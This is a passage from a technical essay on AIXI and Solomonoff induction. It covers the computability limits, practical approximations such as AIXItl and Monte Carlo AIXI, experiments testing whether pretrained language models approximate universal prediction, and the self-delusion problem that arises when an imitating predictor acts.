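- $e_t$ is a possible percept at step $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward in it.
- $U$ is a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program.
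- The last sum covers every program $q$ that would print exactly these percepts, past and imagined, in response to these actions.

Strictly, one should divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the actual history. Hutter leaves out this division because the total is the same for every action, so it can't change which action is best.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Consider again the agent with a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. If it goes left for $m$ steps, it earns $0.6m$. It could instead go right once to see what happens. If A is true, the trial earns nothing and the agent goes left for the remaining $m-1$ steps. If B is true, it earns 1 at every step. The expected total is

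$$0.8\times0.6(m-1)+0.2\times m=0.68m-0.48$$

This is more than $0.6m$ only if $m$ is greater than 6.

| Planning horizon | Always left | Try right once, then take the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.28 |
| 20 | 12 | 13.12 |

Left gives the same reward in both environments, so the agent learns nothing by choosing it first and should try right either immediately or never. The equation contains no bonus for curiosity, so trying right, like the repair agent's test, has value only because the agent can act on the result.

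The prior also affects the choice. If B's program is $d$ bits longer than A's, then by the same calculation the trial is worthwhile when $m$ exceeds $1.5\times2^d$. With $d=2$ this is 6, and with $d=10$ it is 1,536. Each additional bit doubles the horizon needed to make testing the hypothesis worthwhile. If going right in A were a trap that ended all future reward, the trial would yield only $0.2m$, so AIXI would not go right at any horizon.

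### What the theorems guarantee

AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Being optimal on average guarantees little about how well it does in any one environment.

The strongest result about individual environments is a bound on prediction error. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible percepts, of the squared difference between the probabilities that $\xi$ and the true environment $\mu$ give the percept. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) shows that if $\mu$ is computable, the expected total error over all time is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For an environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, that is less than 700 over infinitely many steps, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

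But this covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. With a horizon of three, the agent in the example goes left forever. It predicts its reward of 0.6 perfectly and never learns what reward it would have received for going right.

No comparable guarantee exists for reward. Hutter gives an example of two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. The action that leads to 1 in one environment leads to 0 in the other, so any agent that doesn't know which environment it is in will fail completely in one of them.

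Even without traps, acting can be far harder than predicting. In another of Hutter's examples, only one output is correct, and after each attempt the agent learns only whether it was right. If the correct output is an arbitrary 20-bit password, any agent may need more than a million attempts. A predictor that sees the password after its first wrong guess can repeat it from then on. Hutter stresses that this is not a flaw in AIXI, since no other unbiased agent could do better.

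Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy has this property. For any policy and any alternative, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action where the two first diverge, and 0 forever if it takes the alternative's. The alternative does worse in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well in every environment.

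Leike and Hutter cite a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI does not eventually act optimally in every computable environment. For narrower classes of environments, Hutter proved that if some policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment of the class, then a Bayesian agent whose prior covers just that class does so too. Such classes include processes in which the agent can always recover from a mistake. The theorem does not apply to AIXI, whose prior is not restricted to such a class. AIXI's behaviour also depends on the choice of universal machine, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice can prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal action.

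### Why no computer can run AIXI

The sum over programs is the first obstacle. Weighing a sequence of percepts requires knowing which programs print it, but some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and no general method can distinguish these from slow ones. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it prints the right percepts. The estimate rises towards the true value, but the computer cannot determine how much is still missing.

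Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If such a program existed, one could write an environment that runs it and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards. This environment is computable, so it has a positive prior weight $w$.

If AIXI acts in this environment, it receives 0 at every step and gradually learns to expect 0 from its own policy. The percepts never contradict the true environment, so that environment's weight never falls below $w$. Deviating is therefore always worth at least $w$, on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. Eventually AIXI expects less than $w$ from continuing, so it should deviate. But by definition AIXI always follows its own policy, which is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

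One can ask for less, namely a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right action, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter show that exact AIXI is out of reach even of this, for two reasons:

- Two actions may be exactly equal in value, and no finite calculation can confirm a tie.
- Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action pays 1 and then the environment stops, while another pays 0.01 and the environment continues with no further reward. The original definition favours the second action.

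An ending of this kind corresponds to a program in the mixture that stops printing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss whether to interpret it as a chance of death or as total ignorance of what comes next. Both obstacles disappear, and a self-revising program exists, if we count every reward the agent receives and accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. So a computer can approximate AIXI in principle, but Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

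### AIXItl

Hutter's original 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, already contained the idea for a computable substitute for AIXI. An obvious approach is to keep only environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run within time $t$, and to plan with those by brute force. Hutter shows that this approach is guaranteed to perform at least as well as other brute-force planners do in much less time. This guarantee is of little use in chess, because brute-force players are weak.

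AIXItl instead searches over complete agents:

1. Go through all strings of a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its own expected reward.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, run every remaining program for at most time $t$. Each one proposes an action and a figure for the reward it expects. If it runs out of time, its figure is 0.
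4. Take the action with the highest figure.

The proofs prevent a bad program from winning by reporting a huge reward. Hutter proved that AIXItl always reports at least as much expected reward as any program within the limits that has such a proof. The computation time per step is proportional to $2^l\cdot t$. If programs can be 1,000 bits long, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, there are up to about $10^{301}$ of them to run at each step. The initial search for proofs takes even longer.

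The guarantee has gaps even if one ignores the computation required. AIXItl rejects a program that acts well if the program can't justify its actions in this form. AIXItl can also select a different program at each step, so each has to continue plans that others began. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes stronger agents along these lines and drops AIXItl's requirement that rewards can't be negative. These constructions show what is possible with finite computation, but they can't be used on problems of realistic size.

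### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation to AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. They replaced the sum over programs and the expectimax calculation with methods that need much less computation.

The agent uses context trees instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit of a percept from the bits just before it. In one example, if the last bit was 0 and the one before it was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a context has occurred nine times and a 1 came next in two of those cases, the estimate is $(2+\tfrac12)/(9+1)=0.25$.

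Nobody knows in advance how many previous bits matter, so the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$, giving more weight to trees with shorter descriptions. Computing this average one tree at a time would take time of order $2^{2^D}$, but an algorithm called context tree weighting computes exactly the same average in time proportional to $D$.

The agent uses the bits of its own actions as context but never learns to predict them. In reinforcement learning for language models, by contrast, only the tokens that the model wrote contribute to the update.

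To plan, the agent samples possible futures from its own predictions and builds a tree of the ones it has tried. Within the tree, it favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Beyond the edge of the tree, it picks random actions until it reaches the horizon, then uses the total reward to update the average rewards along the path. Its predictions change with each imagined percept, so the search can discover that an action is worth taking for the information it provides. With enough samples, the averages converge to the expectimax values. In the largest test, the agent sampled 500 futures, while full expectimax over four steps would have had to consider up to $2^{104}$, or about $2\times10^{31}$.

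Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In the Tiger problem, there is gold behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the gold and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It loses 1 point each time it listens, and each report of the tiger's position is correct 85% of the time. Not counting the points lost by listening, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average after one report and gains about 6.7 after two reports that agree. In the extended version, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and has to stand up before it can open a door.

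The table shows how much experience and how many simulations per decision the agent needed to play close to optimally on eight of the problems. The last column is for a simpler planner that uses the same predictions but assumes that every action after the first is random.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Reward per step | Reward per step, simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
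| Corridor with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

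The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on these problems. Multi-step planning made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where listening is useless unless the agent then stands up and opens the right door. Veness and colleagues think an accurate model mattered more than planning ahead on most of their problems. Good results on such tests are therefore weak evidence of good planning.

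The ninth problem was a version of the video game Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when chasing them is worthwhile, and it sometimes played erratically in long empty corridors.

The agent is a long way from AIXI in two respects. Its trees used at most the last 96 bits of history, and one step of Pacman takes 26 bits, so its predictions there depended on fewer than four steps. It also planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead. With a horizon of 4, it would never try going right in the example above. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions while it was learning, nearly all the time at first and then less and less often. AIXI does not need this, because with a long enough horizon it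 explores whenever it expects to gain more reward than it gives up.

One participant in the AIXI Labs discussion called language models "the best known AIXI approximation". For that to be true, they have to approximate AIXI better than agents like this, among other alternatives. These agents can represent only a narrow range of environments, so language models can easily beat them in that respect.

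### The working parts

A comparison between AIXI and a language model has to look for a counterpart to each of these:

- A set of hypotheses that includes every computable environment.
- A prior that halves the weight of a hypothesis for each additional bit.
- An update of the weights after every percept, for as long as the agent runs.
- A prediction of what would follow each available action, including actions the agent has never taken.
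- A reward that arrives with each percept, and whose expected total the agent maximises.
- A search that takes the maximum over actions and the average over percepts, and updates the weights within each imagined future.
- A planning horizon long enough for the agent to make use of what it learns.

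## How close pretraining comes to Solomonoff induction

Pretraining lowers log loss without using a list of hypotheses, a prior or Bayes' rule. But if the training text comes from many sources, the predictor with the lowest possible log loss behaves exactly as if it had started with a prior over those sources and updated it by Bayes' rule. If that prior were universal, the predictor would be Solomonoff induction.

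### From log loss to a Bayesian mixture

A source might be an author, a file format or a computer program. Suppose each training sequence arises in two steps. Chance selects a source $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$, and that source then produces the sequence $x$ with probability $\nu(x)$. The overall probability of $x$ is a mixture:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

The learner sees the sequence but not the source. If it gives $x$ the probability $\rho(x)$, its expected log loss is

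$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log\rho(x)\big]=H(\xi)+\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The first term, the entropy of $\xi$, doesn't depend on the learner. The second is never negative and is zero only if $\rho=\xi$. So the learner with the lowest expected loss is the mixture itself. Dividing the mixture's probability for $t+1$ tokens by its probability for the first $t$ gives its prediction of the next token:

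$$\xi(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_\nu w_\nu(x_{1:t})\;\nu(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}),\qquad w_\nu(x_{1:t})=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{1:t})}$$

The formula on the right is Bayes' rule, which AIXI applies to environments in the same way.

For example, suppose 90% of training sequences are tosses of a fair coin, written as 0s and 1s, and the other 10% consist only of 1s. The best predictor then behaves as follows:

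| 1s seen so far, and no 0s | Weight on the source that prints only 1s | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

One can get the same numbers by counting training sequences, without considering their sources. Of all the training sequences, 21.25% begin with three 1s and 15.625% begin with four, so three opening 1s are followed by another 1 in about 74% of cases (15.625/21.25). A network that minimises log loss has to match this frequency, which is also the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

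This gives an account of in-context learning. The network's parameters stay fixed while the probability it assigns to another 1 rises from 0.55 to 0.996 over ten digits. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, describe this as amortised prediction, because training happens once and produces a procedure that then adapts to each new text. The same account covers the model that continues a text in an invented code, even if it has never seen that code before. If the training text contained many different codes, the mixture also gives some weight to new ones, and a few sentences are enough to shift most of the weight to the right one.

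The mixture's total loss exceeds that of source $\nu$ by at most $\log(1/w_\nu)$, because $\xi(x)$ is at least $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. In the example, on an endless run of 1s, the mixture loses at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, more than a predictor that knew the sequence from the start. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this bound holds on every sequence, whatever produced it.

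### What a universal prior would add

In this derivation, the prior probability of each source is its frequency in the training data. If the data covered every computable source, with frequencies proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, the same steps would yield Solomonoff induction.

A simple way to produce such data is to toss a coin for each bit of a program, run the program and record what it prints. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, retells an old comparison in which a monkey at a computer will produce the works of Shakespeare sooner than a monkey at a typewriter, because it only has to type a program that prints them.

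Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) turn this into a training method in *Learning Universal Predictors*. There are infinitely many programs, some run forever, and some print without end, so they limit program length, running time and output length. They prove that the frequencies in a growing sample converge to the prior with these limits, and that this prior converges to Solomonoff's as the limits rise. A network trained on the samples would also converge if it could represent the result and the training algorithm could find it, but they call these assumptions unrealistic. Under mild conditions, any computable way of sampling that gives every program some chance, not just fair coin tosses, still leads to a universal predictor. This lets them sample programs in a way that makes interesting ones 137 times as common.

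In a language model's training text, a source's weight depends instead on how much of it people have written. Recipes get a large weight although the shortest program that writes plausible recipes must be long, and the output of a ten-character program gets almost none unless people have posted it. Pretraining on text can therefore produce a Bayesian mixture whose prior depends on what people write. In-context learning is good evidence for the mixture, but it would occur with almost any prior that covers many sources, so it is weak evidence that the prior is universal. Grau-Moya and colleagues do say that one could read the in-context abilities of language models as a sign of a rough approximation to Solomonoff induction. They also consider human text an advantage, since random programs seldom resemble the tasks people want done.

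### No computable predictor learns every pattern

Even perfect training on perfect data could not make a network a universal predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction, and Sterkenburg gives a short version.

For every computable predictor of binary digits, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. This applies to language models because they are computable predictors. We can construct the sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the digits so far and appending a digit to which it gave a probability of ½ or less. A computer can follow this procedure, so the sequence is computable. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit, while a program that follows the procedure can compute each digit in advance.

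Solomonoff induction escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can run it. If a computable predictor fails on some sequence, adding that sequence to its list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, the enlarged predictor takes more time to run and has another sequence it fails on. Sterkenburg shows that approximating Solomonoff induction by running more programs for longer doesn't avoid the problem either. Anyone who wants a prediction has to stop at some point. If a computable rule decides when, Putnam's argument applies to the whole procedure, and if not, nobody can carry the procedure out.

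This rules out language models as universal predictors, but it is little evidence of how well they predict the sequences they are given in practice. The recipe must include a copy of the predictor. If the predictor is a network that takes a trillion bits to describe, the recipe is about a trillion bits long, and its weight in the universal prior is about 2 to the minus one trillion. Even Solomonoff induction is not guaranteed to learn such a sequence before its cumulative loss reaches about a trillion bits.

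### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested how close real networks come to Solomonoff induction. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes each. These included transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, each up to 256 symbols long.

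Their most informative test replaced the class of all programs with a smaller class of sources, the binary context trees that Monte Carlo AIXI uses as models. Context tree weighting computes the exact mixture for this class, so the networks' predictions could be checked against it. The largest transformer matched the exact mixture, with almost identical predictions on a sample sequence, and the largest LSTM was nearly as good. Neither network had Bayes' rule programmed into it, so this is direct evidence that minimising log loss can produce a Bayesian mixture in practice as well as in theory.

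For the universal case, "Learning Universal Predictors" trained networks on the output of random programs, written in a language with seven instructions and run for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Solomonoff induction's loss on these sequences can't be computed, so the paper used an upper bound, which it calculated by removing useless instructions from the program behind each sequence and taking the prior probability of what remained. If a program of $k$ bits prints a sequence, Solomonoff induction loses at most about $k$ bits on it. All the networks did better than this bound although they never saw the programs, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But the bound is loose. Many other programs may print the same sequence, so Solomonoff induction may lose far less than $k$ bits, and a network could beat the bound while still predicting much worse than Solomonoff induction.

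Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested transfer to new tasks, and found that training transformers on program outputs made them slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers failed on test sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length used in training, while LSTMs did best. A Bayesian mixture, by contrast, predicts better as a sequence goes on, and the guarantees of Solomonoff induction are about this improvement. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

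A network trained this way also has to learn which programming language produced its data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal learner for this problem, which keeps a prior over universal priors. This learner is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

### A text model on the same kind of data

These networks were trained on program outputs, whereas language models are claimed to learn something similar from text. In 2025, Wyeth, now the director of AIXI Labs, tested this claim in a one-week project on GPT-2, a family of small language models from 2019. The models received 10,000 binary sequences printed by random programs, written as digits separated by commas, and Wyeth counted only the probabilities they gave to 0 and 1. For comparison, Wyeth trained a transformer on program outputs, for about a tenth as many steps as in the original work, and fitted context-tree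 models to 10,000 other sequences.

The specially trained transformer had the lowest loss, but not by much. All the GPT-2 models easily beat the context trees, with no training for the task. If they had failed, that would have been strong evidence against the idea that text models approximate Solomonoff induction, so their success is some evidence for it. That evidence is limited, because a model that had only learned from text to continue repeated patterns might also have beaten these baselines. Wyeth left open whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work on such data.

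Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed to have a slight edge on long sequences. This is some evidence against the idea that scale brings text models closer to Solomonoff induction. Wyeth suggested that larger models may have stronger priors about text, and so take longer to adapt to non-text data. If so, training on text can improve a model's prior for text while making it less universal. GPT-2 models are tiny by today's standards, so the experiment needs repeating with current ones.

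### Training on computer-generated data alone

Other researchers have asked whether data with no human content can prepare a network for human data. Bloem starts from random characters, which contain nothing to learn, and passes them through small LSTMs with random weights, which makes the output partly predictable. The training program then feeds some of this output through new random networks, so later sequences have gone through many rounds of computation. Bloem proves that a mixture over enough rounds covers whatever a universal computer can print in a given number of steps, but the guaranteed weight on each output shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

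A transformer trained only on this material then predicted six simple datasets it had never seen. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible characters takes 8 bits per character, and the transformer needed fewer on all six. On some of them, it also beat a Markov model that learned from the same text and predicted each character from up to five previous ones. Larger transformers did better. After some further training on real data, the transformer had learned faster and generalised better than one trained on the same data from scratch. But on some of Bloem's artificial test sources, the transformer still predicted less well than the Markov model, even though a better predictor was known to exist.

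In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) use a second network to propose the programs. A computer runs them, and a learner trains on the bytes they print. Reinforcement learning rewards the second network for programs at the edge of what the learner can manage, as measured by how well the learner's weight updates on them align with its recent direction of progress. The learner's loss on natural data it never trained on fell predictably as computation increased, and the learner could pick up new tasks from examples in its context.

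So networks trained only on program outputs can learn broadly useful prediction skills. This suggests that the universal prior has practical relevance, since patterns common in program outputs evidently recur in text and other natural data. But it doesn't show that a network trained on text ends up with such a prior.

Ebtekar and colleagues add that training data alone can't make a network generalise well, because fitting any number of sequences doesn't determine what the network will do on a new one. If these networks generalise well, some preference for simple patterns must come from their design or from the training algorithm. One mechanism they mention is that when a network is wider than it needs to be, a disproportionate share of its possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks are related to short programs but are not the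 same thing, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the preference extends to all short programs.

### A proof that would fit any predictor

Wan and Mei offer a formal argument that would make much of this experimental work unnecessary. They use the fact that a language model can compress text. For any text $x$, they construct programs that contain a compressed version of $x$, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed with which the model continues the text. The model itself is built into the computer, so it adds nothing to the length of the programs. Adding up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all seeds gives a quantity $\overline M(x)$. The argument then has three steps:

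1. These programs are some of the programs that count towards the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$, so $\overline M(x)\le M(x)$.
2. A lower loss means a shorter compressed text, so training raises $\overline M(x)$ towards $M(x)$.
3. Dividing $\overline M$ for $t+1$ tokens by $\overline M$ for $t$ tokens gives the model's own next-token probability, apart from a factor that normalisation removes. So the model's prediction approximates Solomonoff induction.

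The first step is correct, but it only gives an upper bound on $\overline M$. A 1,000-bit program, say, can print the first million binary digits of π, so $M$ gives them a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. A model that predicts the digits no better than chance needs about a million bits to encode them, so $\overline M$ gives them a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The inequality holds, but $M$ is larger by a factor of about $2^{999{,}000}$. Training moves $\overline M$ toward $M$, but that doesn't establish that it ever gets close.

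The third step needs more than that, because it replaces a ratio of two values of $M$ with a ratio of two values of $\overline M$, and a lower bound on each value doesn't determine their ratio. Wan and Mei assume this approximation and do not derive it. The calculation also uses no property of a trained language model, so it can't be evidence about language models. With a predictor that gives every digit a probability of ½, the same steps lead to the conclusion that tossing a coin approximates Solomonoff induction.

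Wan and Mei also gave four small language models ten labelled examples and asked them to classify messages. Examples whose correct label the model had found improbable worked better than examples it had found easy, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy at recognising spam rose from 77% to 90%, while in another case the gain was only 0.1 percentage points. The result may be useful for choosing examples, but many other theories of learning also imply that surprising examples teach more than familiar ones. Wan and Mei also didn't compare either kind of example with randomly chosen ones.

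### Close on average, far off in one environment

Li and Teng work out what follows if training gets close to the ideal mixture without reaching it. They measure the shortfall by $\eta=\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$, the number of bits by which the predictor's expected loss exceeds the minimum. They measure prediction error by the same total squared error as in the bound for AIXI's predictions.

If we draw environments from the prior, the average extra error is at most $(\ln 2)\,\eta$. In a particular environment with prior weight $w$, however, the total error can be of order

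$$\log\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}$$

The ideal mixture has only the first of these terms. If $\eta=0.01$ and $w=2^{-20}$, and we ignore constant factors, the average extra error is about 0.01. In the particular environment, the ideal mixture has an error of about 20, and the approximation's error may be larger by $0.01\times2^{20}$, or about 10,486.

Li and Teng show with a simple construction that the second term is unavoidable. Suppose an environment prints one fixed sequence whose opening digits have probability $2^{-20}$ under the mixture. The ideal predictor is changed only after this opening, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 10,485 digits. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening occurs in only about one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture, so the expected loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. In the chosen environment,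 however, the opening always occurs, so the predictor is useless for the next 10,485 steps.

The example understates the problem, because under a universal prior a weight of $2^{-20}$ belongs to an environment whose program is only about 20 bits long, less than three characters of text. For a 100-bit program, the second term is about $10^{28}$. So for nearly every environment of interest, a small $\eta$ guarantees nothing by itself. The theorem shows that some predictors this close to the ideal have such holes and that low average loss can't rule them out, but it doesn't show that trained networks have them.

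An $\eta$ of 0.01 is also very optimistic, because $\eta$ is the total excess loss over the whole sequence. A model that loses 0.01 bits per token more than necessary has an $\eta$ of 10 after 1,000 tokens. Nobody can measure $\eta$ for a language model, because the loss that developers observe is the sum of $\eta$ and the entropy of the text, and the entropy is unknown. If the loss on a fixed body of text falls, $\eta$ is falling too, but developers can't tell how much is left. $\eta$ is also the distance to the best mixture for that text, which need not be Solomonoff's.

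A bound for whole families of tasks is more useful for developers. If a family makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data, the average extra error on it, compared with an ideal predictor for that family alone, is of order $\log(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$. With $\eta=0.01$ and a family that makes up 0.1% of the data, the bound is about 20. If developers add enough examples to raise the share to 10% and train to the same accuracy, the bound drops to about 3.4. This is a reason to collect or generate data for important but rare tasks, as developers already do.

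Li and Teng also analyze learning from a finite sample, but only when test sequences are the same length as the training sequences. They leave open the case of longer sequences, on which the transformers in the experiments above failed. All these bounds assume a predictor that neither reads its own outputs nor influences what comes next. Suwandi considers how to extend them to agents that act.

### Whether Solomonoff induction is the right ideal

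Sterkenburg doubts that describing machine learning as an approach to Solomonoff induction is helpful. The universal prior depends on a choice of universal computer, and different choices can give very different probabilities to the same text. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal computer and set limits on length and time so that the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei come close to doing this in their proof when they build the language model into the universal computer. If every computable method counts as an approximation, saying that language models do is uninformative.

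Sterkenburg also finds the ideal of little use as advice. It doesn't specify which universal computer to aim for, and every computable approximation loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, its success on all computable patterns. Even the preference for simplicity may give no guidance, because any predictor favours whatever is short in some code, so "simple" can mean anything until somebody picks the code. Sterkenburg recommends studying the particular biases that networks have and the data those biases suit.

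Ebtekar and colleagues, who cite this critique, agree that simplicity is relative but think some starting bias is unavoidable. In their example, a function maps the integers from 0 to 18 to integers in the same range, and we know only that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, split equally among the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would guess that 0 maps to 0, but $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ modulo 19 also fits the three observations and maps 0 to 9. Experience with earlier problems doesn't tell us which function to choose, because any number of rules fit those problems too and disagree about the next one.

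Their proposal is to measure simplicity from where the learner stands. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for somebody with an internet connection, a one-line command retrieves it. They therefore give the universal computer access to everything the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point, and count only the bits needed on top of that. Let $M^q$ be Solomonoff's predictor with access to information $q$. They prove that on any data $x$, another predictor with code $p$ can beat it by at most

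$$L(M^q,x)-L(p,x)\;\le\;\text{information about }x\text{ that is in }p\text{ but not in }q$$

where $L$ is log loss and a constant that depends only on the computer is left out. Suppose a rival program contains 8 million bits of specialised weather data. Without access to those data, the classical guarantee would allow the rival an advantage of up to 8 million bits. If the data are already on the learner's disk, the advantage is limited to the constant. A program that happens to contain next year's weather could still win, but nobody has a way to write one except by luck.

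This is a good answer to the question of which computer to choose, at least when $q$ is rich, but it doesn't address the objection about approximations. The theorem limits how much any predictor can beat $M^q$, so it would hold even if language models predicted much worse than $M^q$. To argue that frontier systems are roughly close to $M^q$, Ebtekar and colleagues rely on indirect evidence, such as in-context learning, the experiments with random programs, and signs that networks favour simple functions before training.

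The two sides interpret some of that evidence differently. Mingard and colleagues found that networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, counting a function as simple if a standard compression algorithm can shorten it. Ebtekar and colleagues see this as a possible sign of a universal bias. Sterkenburg sees a particular bias that resembles one compression algorithm and suits a lot of real data, and thinks calling it a stand-in for the universal prior explains nothing further.

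Researchers can largely answer the objection that anything counts as an approximation by fixing the prior before they look at the network. They did this in the experiment with context trees, and the transformer came very close to a target it could have missed. Nobody has specified a comparable target for language models and text, but researchers could still test these models on sequences where a bias towards short programs and a bias towards familiar repetition lead to different predictions. One such sequence is the binary numbers written one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). A very short program prints it, but a predictor that looks only at a fixed number of previous digits does no better than chance in the long run. If larger language models learned many unfamiliar sequences of this kind from fewer digits than smaller models need, that would be better evidence for the universal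 reading than a lower loss on text.

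## What changes when a predictor acts

A pretrained model learns from text that people wrote. When it runs as an agent, its context also includes its own output, and the same words can carry different information depending on who wrote them. An engineer who writes "the fault is in B" has probably looked, so the sentence is evidence about the fault. It is not evidence if a model wrote it after giving A and B similar probabilities. AIXI doesn't have the problem of taking its own output as evidence, because it treats its actions as choices and revises the weights on its hypotheses only when a percept arrives.

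### Observing an action and setting one

The program in the earlier example has one bug, which is in function A in 60% of cases and in function B otherwise. Suppose the training transcripts come from engineers who had read a crash report naming the faulty function, but the transcripts omit the report. The engineers always repair the right function on the first try, so 60% of the transcripts read "repair A, accepted" and 40% read "repair B, accepted". The predictor with the lowest log loss gives "repair A" a probability of 0.6 and gives "accepted" a probability of 1 after either repair.

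These predictions describe the engineers perfectly. But if the model samples its own repairs from these predictions, it repairs A 60% of the time regardless of where the fault is. It then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but still predicts "accepted" with certainty. A planner that relied on these predictions would value an immediate repair at 1 and have no reason to run a test first.

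Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion. In their example, a demonstrator knows which of two boxes holds a prize, and an imitator that doesn't know predicts the prize with probability 1 whichever box it opens. The right figure is ½. Let $\theta$ be the fact that the demonstrator knew, $a$ the action and $e$ the percept that follows. There are two ways to update on them:

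$$P(\theta\mid a,e)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(e\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),e)\propto P(\theta)\,P(e\mid\theta,a)$$

The first formula conditions on an action that somebody else took. The second is for an action the predictor took itself, which causality researchers write as $\mathrm{do}(a)$. The formulas differ only in the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, which appears in the first and makes the action count as evidence about $\theta$. Including it is correct when the action was taken by an engineer who had read the crash report, but not when it was taken by a model that hadn't. AIXI updates by the second formula.

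Over many steps, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But an imitator that conditions on its own action also multiplies those odds by six, because the demonstrator picks the best machine six times as often as any other. The odds therefore double, and the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

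In one run of 20 rounds, such an imitator chose the same bad machine 19 times, never tried the best one, and won only five times. It settled on a bad machine in two of three runs. When Ortega and colleagues had the imitator treat its actions as interventions, it ended up choosing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

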